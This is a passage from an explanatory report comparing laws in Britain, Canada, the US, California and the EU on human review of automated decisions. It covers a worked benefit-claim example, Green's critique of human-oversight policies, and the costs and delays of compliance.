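Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets an organisation automate most significant decisions on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. Its main rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The organisation must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so the rules still apply when an official only presses a button.

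Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must intervene at specified points and a human must make the final decision. The department must document decisions, explain denials and tell people how to challenge them. The Treasury Board, which issued the directive, can take action against a department that ignores it, but there are no fines like those in the GDPR. A claimant would normally use the department's own appeal process or ask a court to review the decision.

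In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets rules for how federal agencies manage "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had until April 2026 to provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and the memorandum creates no rights that the public can enforce in court.

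An older constitutional rule gives some Americans more protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. The recipient can speak to an impartial official, who must state the reasons and evidence for the decision. The rule is about procedure and applies whether the state reached its first conclusion by computer or by hand. But in 1976 the court declined to require a hearing before disability benefits are ended, partly because those decisions rest mostly on medical documents.

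California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education or healthcare. Businesses already doing so must comply by 1 January 2027. They must explain the technology and generally let people opt out of it, but they don't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules do not apply if a business involves a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. They also do not cover government agencies, so they would not help someone who was refused a government benefit. Under a separate Californian law, in force since 2025, a licensed health professional, not software alone, must make any decision by an insurer to refuse treatment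 as medically unnecessary.

### Reaching a human in customer service

Some newer laws let customers ask for a person when a company uses automated systems. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that stops large companies from relying only on automated answering and lets callers ask for a person, whom they should normally reach within three minutes. The companies had a year to adapt. Since June 2026, EU rules have let people who buy financial services online ask for a human if the seller uses a chatbot or a similar tool. Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have been able to ask for a human review of an automated credit assessment. Both EU rights apply through national laws that implement EU directives.

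The right to a credit review gives the borrower access to someone who can change the decision, which the right to a phone call may not. An employee could answer the call within three minutes and only read out the same refusal.

The table compares the main laws.

| Law | When must a person act? | Must that person be able to change the result? | Reasons | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
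| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, where an exception allows automation | Yes, according to regulators | Explanation on request | Data protection authorities, the affected person in court |
| AI Act (from December 2027) | During use, but not for every decision | Yes | Automatic logs, explanation on request | National regulators, AI Office |
| Platform Work Directive | Before suspending or ending an account, otherwise on request | Yes | In writing for serious decisions | Data protection and labour authorities, workers in court |
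| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | On request | Implied by the right to contest | Information about the decision | Data protection regulator, the affected person in court |
| Canadian directive | Before the decision at levels III and IV | Yes, at levels III and IV | Decisions documented, denials explained | Treasury Board, courts on review |
| US federal memorandum | As the agency considers suitable | Not spelled out | Impact assessment for the system | The agency and the White House budget office |
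| California's business rules | On appeal, or before the decision to avoid the rules | Yes | Explanation on request | Privacy regulator, state attorney general |

Most of these laws entitle the affected person to some explanation. They contain much less about recording an operator's reasons for overriding the system, and an agency needs that record to learn from its overrides.

### One refused claim in two countries

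Suppose a woman's brothers send her money for their father's burial. A program counts the money as income and refuses her claim for a means-tested benefit, and no person reviews the claim. Her legal options would differ between Britain and Canada.

In Britain, the agency would have to tell her about the automated decision, let her explain the deposit and have a person intervene if she asked. She could send the undertaker's receipt, which she could not do on appeal under the South African regulations at issue in the grant litigation. The 2025 Act does not require the agency to pay her while she waits, and it does not change what counts as income. If the benefit rules count gifts as income, the official would have to refuse her too. Under social security law, she could usually ask for a reconsideration and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

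In Canada, her protection would depend on the level assigned to the software through a questionnaire that the department completed before she applied. Level II is for systems with moderate effects that are usually reversible and short-lived, and level III is for those with serious effects that are hard to reverse. An official filling in the questionnaire might consider a missed monthly payment reversible, even though the woman may have no other money for food. At level II the software could refuse her, and she would get an explanation and a way to challenge the decision. At level III an official would have to make the final decision, which would protect her before she lost any money, but only if the official asked about the deposit.

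A hypothetical example shows how much these details matter. Suppose a program would wrongly refuse 1,000 people, 30% of them would ask for a review, and reviewers who hear their explanations would correct 90% of those cases. The British rule would then help 270 people, all after a wait. If Canadian officials checked every refusal in advance using only the file and caught 40% of the mistakes, they would help 400 people before any harm occurred. Using both would help 400 + 600 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 562 people. If the officials caught only 10%, checking in advance would help just 100 people and take far more staff time than reviews on request.

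### Do these laws ask people to do the impossible?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and similar documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do any of the oversight tasks these policies give them. Operators tend to defer to the system, and when they depart from it, they often make the result worse.

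Green's second criticism follows from the first. If oversight does not work, a law that requires it can make a bad system look acceptable. Washington State, for example, allows government agencies to use facial recognition in certain cases on condition that high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". If the reviewers cannot tell a false match from a true one, the condition protects nobody, but it still gives the agency permission to use the software. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

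Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify in writing, before adopting a system, why an algorithm suits the decision. The agency would also have to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could not use the system until the public had reviewed the justification and approved it through a democratic process. Green would bar agencies from using a system that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person in charge. But he does not want governments to ban all algorithms, or to drop human oversight and trust the software.

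A requirement to publish its reasons in advance would have been a better defence against Robodebt than any override. The department would have had to justify income averaging, and lawyers and welfare groups could have objected before it sent any notices.

The criticism is weaker against some of the other laws. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The rights to comment and contest in the GDPR and the British Act mostly lead to a later review, where a person can learn facts the program never had, such as a claimant's explanation that a deposit paid for a burial. Studies of bail judges who reread a file the algorithm has already summarised provide little evidence about how well this kind of review works.

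Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it requires more than oversight. Suppliers must test accuracy, check their data and manage known risks, and even the 2021 proposal that Green quotes called oversight necessary "along with other mechanisms". The text supports this reply, but it would be less convincing if a regulator accepted a stop button as a remedy for poor test results.

Even if the public reviews a benefits system carefully before it is approved, people probably won't think of unusual cases, such as a seamstress whose customers pay through her child's account. Someone still has to be able to deal with these cases when they appear after approval.

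Green's demand for evidence could also be hard for small agencies to meet. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reviewers cut the error rate from 10% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level, an agency would need about 3,200 cases with reviewers and 3,200 without. A national welfare agency handles that many in a day, but a small town may take years. The town could rely on another agency's results if both agencies' staff have similar time, training and information. Until it has evidence, its officials would go on deciding without the system, and if they make more mistakes than the system would, the delay also harms people.

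One of Green's premises in 2022 was that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to novel circumstances, but this no longer describes general-purpose AI models. The change probably strengthens his first criticism, because an official who rereads the same facts has less to add when the system is better.

### Cost and delay

Businesses object that these duties cost too much and slow down useful products. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs for some high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of such systems, and that the 2026 amendments were largely cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. The EU conceded part of the objection when it explained the postponement, saying that late technical standards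 and slow preparation by national authorities had made the burden heavier than expected.

The cost per case depends on how many cases the system handles. If it handles 100,000, €40,400 comes to about 40 cents each. For a small company whose system handles 200, it comes to €202 each, which could be more than the automation saves. Lighter paperwork for small suppliers therefore makes sense, and the 2026 amendments extended some of it to medium-sized companies. But a wrong refusal can hurt a customer just as much when the supplier has few customers, so a small customer base is a poor reason to weaken the override itself.

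Reviewers' wages are a separate annual cost. If a reviewer costs €30 an hour, spending five minutes on each of 100,000 decisions a year would cost €250,000. If people received a review only on request, 3% asked, and each review took half an hour, the cost would fall to €45,000, and each of those people would get six times as much attention. This is a good argument for the British approach where a mistake is easy to reverse and people know that they can ask, but a poor one where they don't find out in time, as in Michigan, because the agency then saves money by not reviewing the cases of people who needed it.

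Postponing the duties also has a drawback. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them will wrongly refuse about 1,300 during the EU's 16-month delay of Article 14. The article would not have prevented all of these refusals, because it gives officials the power to override decisions but lets the agency decide how many cases they review.
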